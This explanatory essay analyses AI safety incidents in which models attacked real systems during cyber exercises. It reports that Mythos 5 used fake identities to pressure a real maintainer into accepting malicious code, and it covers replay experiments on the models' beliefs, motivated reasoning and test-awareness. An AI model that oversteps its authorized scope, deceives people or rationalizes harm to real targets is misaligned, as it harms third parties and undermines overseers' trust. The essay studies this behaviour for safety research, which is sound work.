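Anthropic came closer to changing the belief itself with an unreleased research model from another of the incidents. This model had broken into outside systems, then recognized the name of a real company and stopped. Researchers replayed the record many times from that point. In some runs they edited the evidence, and in others they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning.

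| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the model stopped within ten turns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Evidence: the company now looked fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning: a neutral opening | 14% |
| Reasoning: an opening that called the internet simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning: an opening that called the situation real | 100% |

With the real company's name, the model stopped in about one run in 18, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck. With an opening that stated the conclusion, it stopped every time. By contrast, inserted sentences that the model had not written itself did little to prevent blackmail in Macar and colleagues' experiments. The opening may have worked better here because it fitted the context, since the model had reached the same conclusion at this point in the original run.

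Even so, researchers cannot change a model's beliefs as directly as they can change its text. The model may have become convinced that the company was real, or it may have continued the text in the most natural way, since someone who writes that a target is real will usually go on to write that they must stop.

A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, but gave a different reason. When researchers asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had authorization. The researchers then tested both beliefs. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business barely changed how often the model acted against it (69% of runs before and 67% after). A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs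 the model only read and changed nothing. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

This suggests that the model's belief about whether it had permission mattered more than its belief about whether the situation was real. But a prohibition can also stop a model that has never considered whether it has permission. In reruns of key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had authorized the attack on a real company's system, it admitted every time that nobody had. So its claim of authorization may have been more a response to the researchers' question than a belief that had guided the attack.

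### A second incident, replayed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a separate incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during an exercise. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, unlike in Anthropic's exercises. In August, AISI said its evidence about what the model had believed presented "a mixed picture".

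In October, Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This was harsher than its September judgment, when it found no attempt at concealment in the four earlier incidents. But deceiving the maintainer does not show that the model thought the maintainer was real, because a model could also deceive someone it took for a character in the exercise.

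Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI without an internet connection. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and applied up to 16 edits to it. Some edits removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation. Others added statements that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. The researchers then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation.

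With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it usually stopped, though it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear line stopped the same model. Timing may explain some of the difference. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AISI's corrections were part of a long summary, and the model had up to 50 turns after that to stop following them. The summary also still listed the attack as a next step, ranked above returning to permitted targets.

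The answers and the attacks also came from separate runs. Asking a model about harm makes it consider harm, which it may not do while working. In the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. A model could therefore have the information it needed to answer correctly but not use it when it acted.

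The model's answers did not stay correct either. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it said more often as the attack went on that the maintainer was simulated. Another model judged that in 18 of these runs, what Mythos 5 had observed in the meantime pointed against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the observations pointed towards a connection in only one run.

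### Bad arguments in one direction

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it reached conclusions because those conclusions allowed it to continue, not because the evidence supported them. They collected 15 types of invalid argument from models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise must have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution.

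All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be bad whatever leads a model to make them. A stronger test would use an exercise that the model could complete only if its target were real. If the model's bad arguments then supported the conclusion that the target was real, the task would be a much better explanation of the bias.

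Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. But the bias may have favoured the plan it had already begun more than the task as a whole. One of the 16 edits included the information that the attack could not reach the flag. A model trying only to get the flag should then have tried something else. Instead, as the runs went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the attack would help it complete the exercise.

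### Three readings

The finding that clues alone did not stop Mythos 5 fits at least three readings. The belief in a simulation may have made no difference, because the model would have pursued its task whatever it believed about its targets. The model may have really held the belief and acted on it, while the task made the belief resistant to evidence. Or the belief and the pressure to finish may each have been enough on its own to cause the attack. The table shows what the simplest form of each reading predicts.

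| Reading | Model sees clues that the target is real | Model is convinced that the target is real | Model thinks the target is simulated but is free to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief made no difference | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| The belief mattered but resisted evidence | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Belief and pressure were each enough | Continues | Continues | Continues |

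Changing only the clues would not show which reading is right, because the model would continue under all three. Convincing the model that its target is real would test whether its belief that it was in a simulation was necessary. Removing the pressure while leaving that belief in place would then show whether the belief made no difference or was enough by itself. A model might also need both the belief and the pressure, in which case changing either would stop it.

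Recording what models say as they act also leaves both readings open. In simulated exercises that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, but never while stating that both the systems and the people involved were real. It may have needed to believe that something was fake before it would act, or it may have been going to act anyway and found an excuse each time.

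The research model's results suggest that believing it was in a simulation affected what it did, since the written-in statement that the situation was real always stopped it. Mythos 5's response to the one clear line also suggests that the belief mattered. AISI's replay is the best evidence for the other two readings, but only if Mythos 5 was still convinced that the maintainer was real when it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues could check this in the runs where they questioned the model after every turn. If it took its first harmful step while still answering that the maintainer was real, a belief in the simulation was probably not necessary for that step, but if its answers changed before it acted, the belief may have led it to act.

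There is less evidence about what happens without pressure to finish the task. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. When the model had this option just after losing its original target, it gave up within four turns in every run. When it had the option while debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. The pressure to finish mattered, but at neither point had the model concluded that everything was simulated. Researchers could test that case by writing the conclusion into the model's reasoning and giving it the same option to stop.

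Pressure can also affect what a model does by influencing its belief that it is in a simulation. When researchers gave the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, but it always started looking for others that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching for a target it is allowed to attack may eventually mistake a real one for a simulated one.

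For the research model, the second reading seems best. Mythos 5 is harder to classify, but "the belief made no difference" is probably too strong, since a clear and recent statement that the internet was real changed what it did. If so, the explanation Anthropic gave in July was more incomplete than false. Like the reason Bortolotti's Sylvia gave for choosing her stockings, it named a belief but not its source. An engineer who relied on this explanation would have closed the internet connection but left the bias in the model.

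### Reasons for holding back

The same problem arises when models behave well. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. The two newer models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

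These are better reasons, but they may not be what caused the improvement. The newer Claude models also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they would act as their developers intend. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. A model that writes "this is out of scope" might have held back for that reason, because it thought someone was checking, or both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the test while keeping the task's limits the same.
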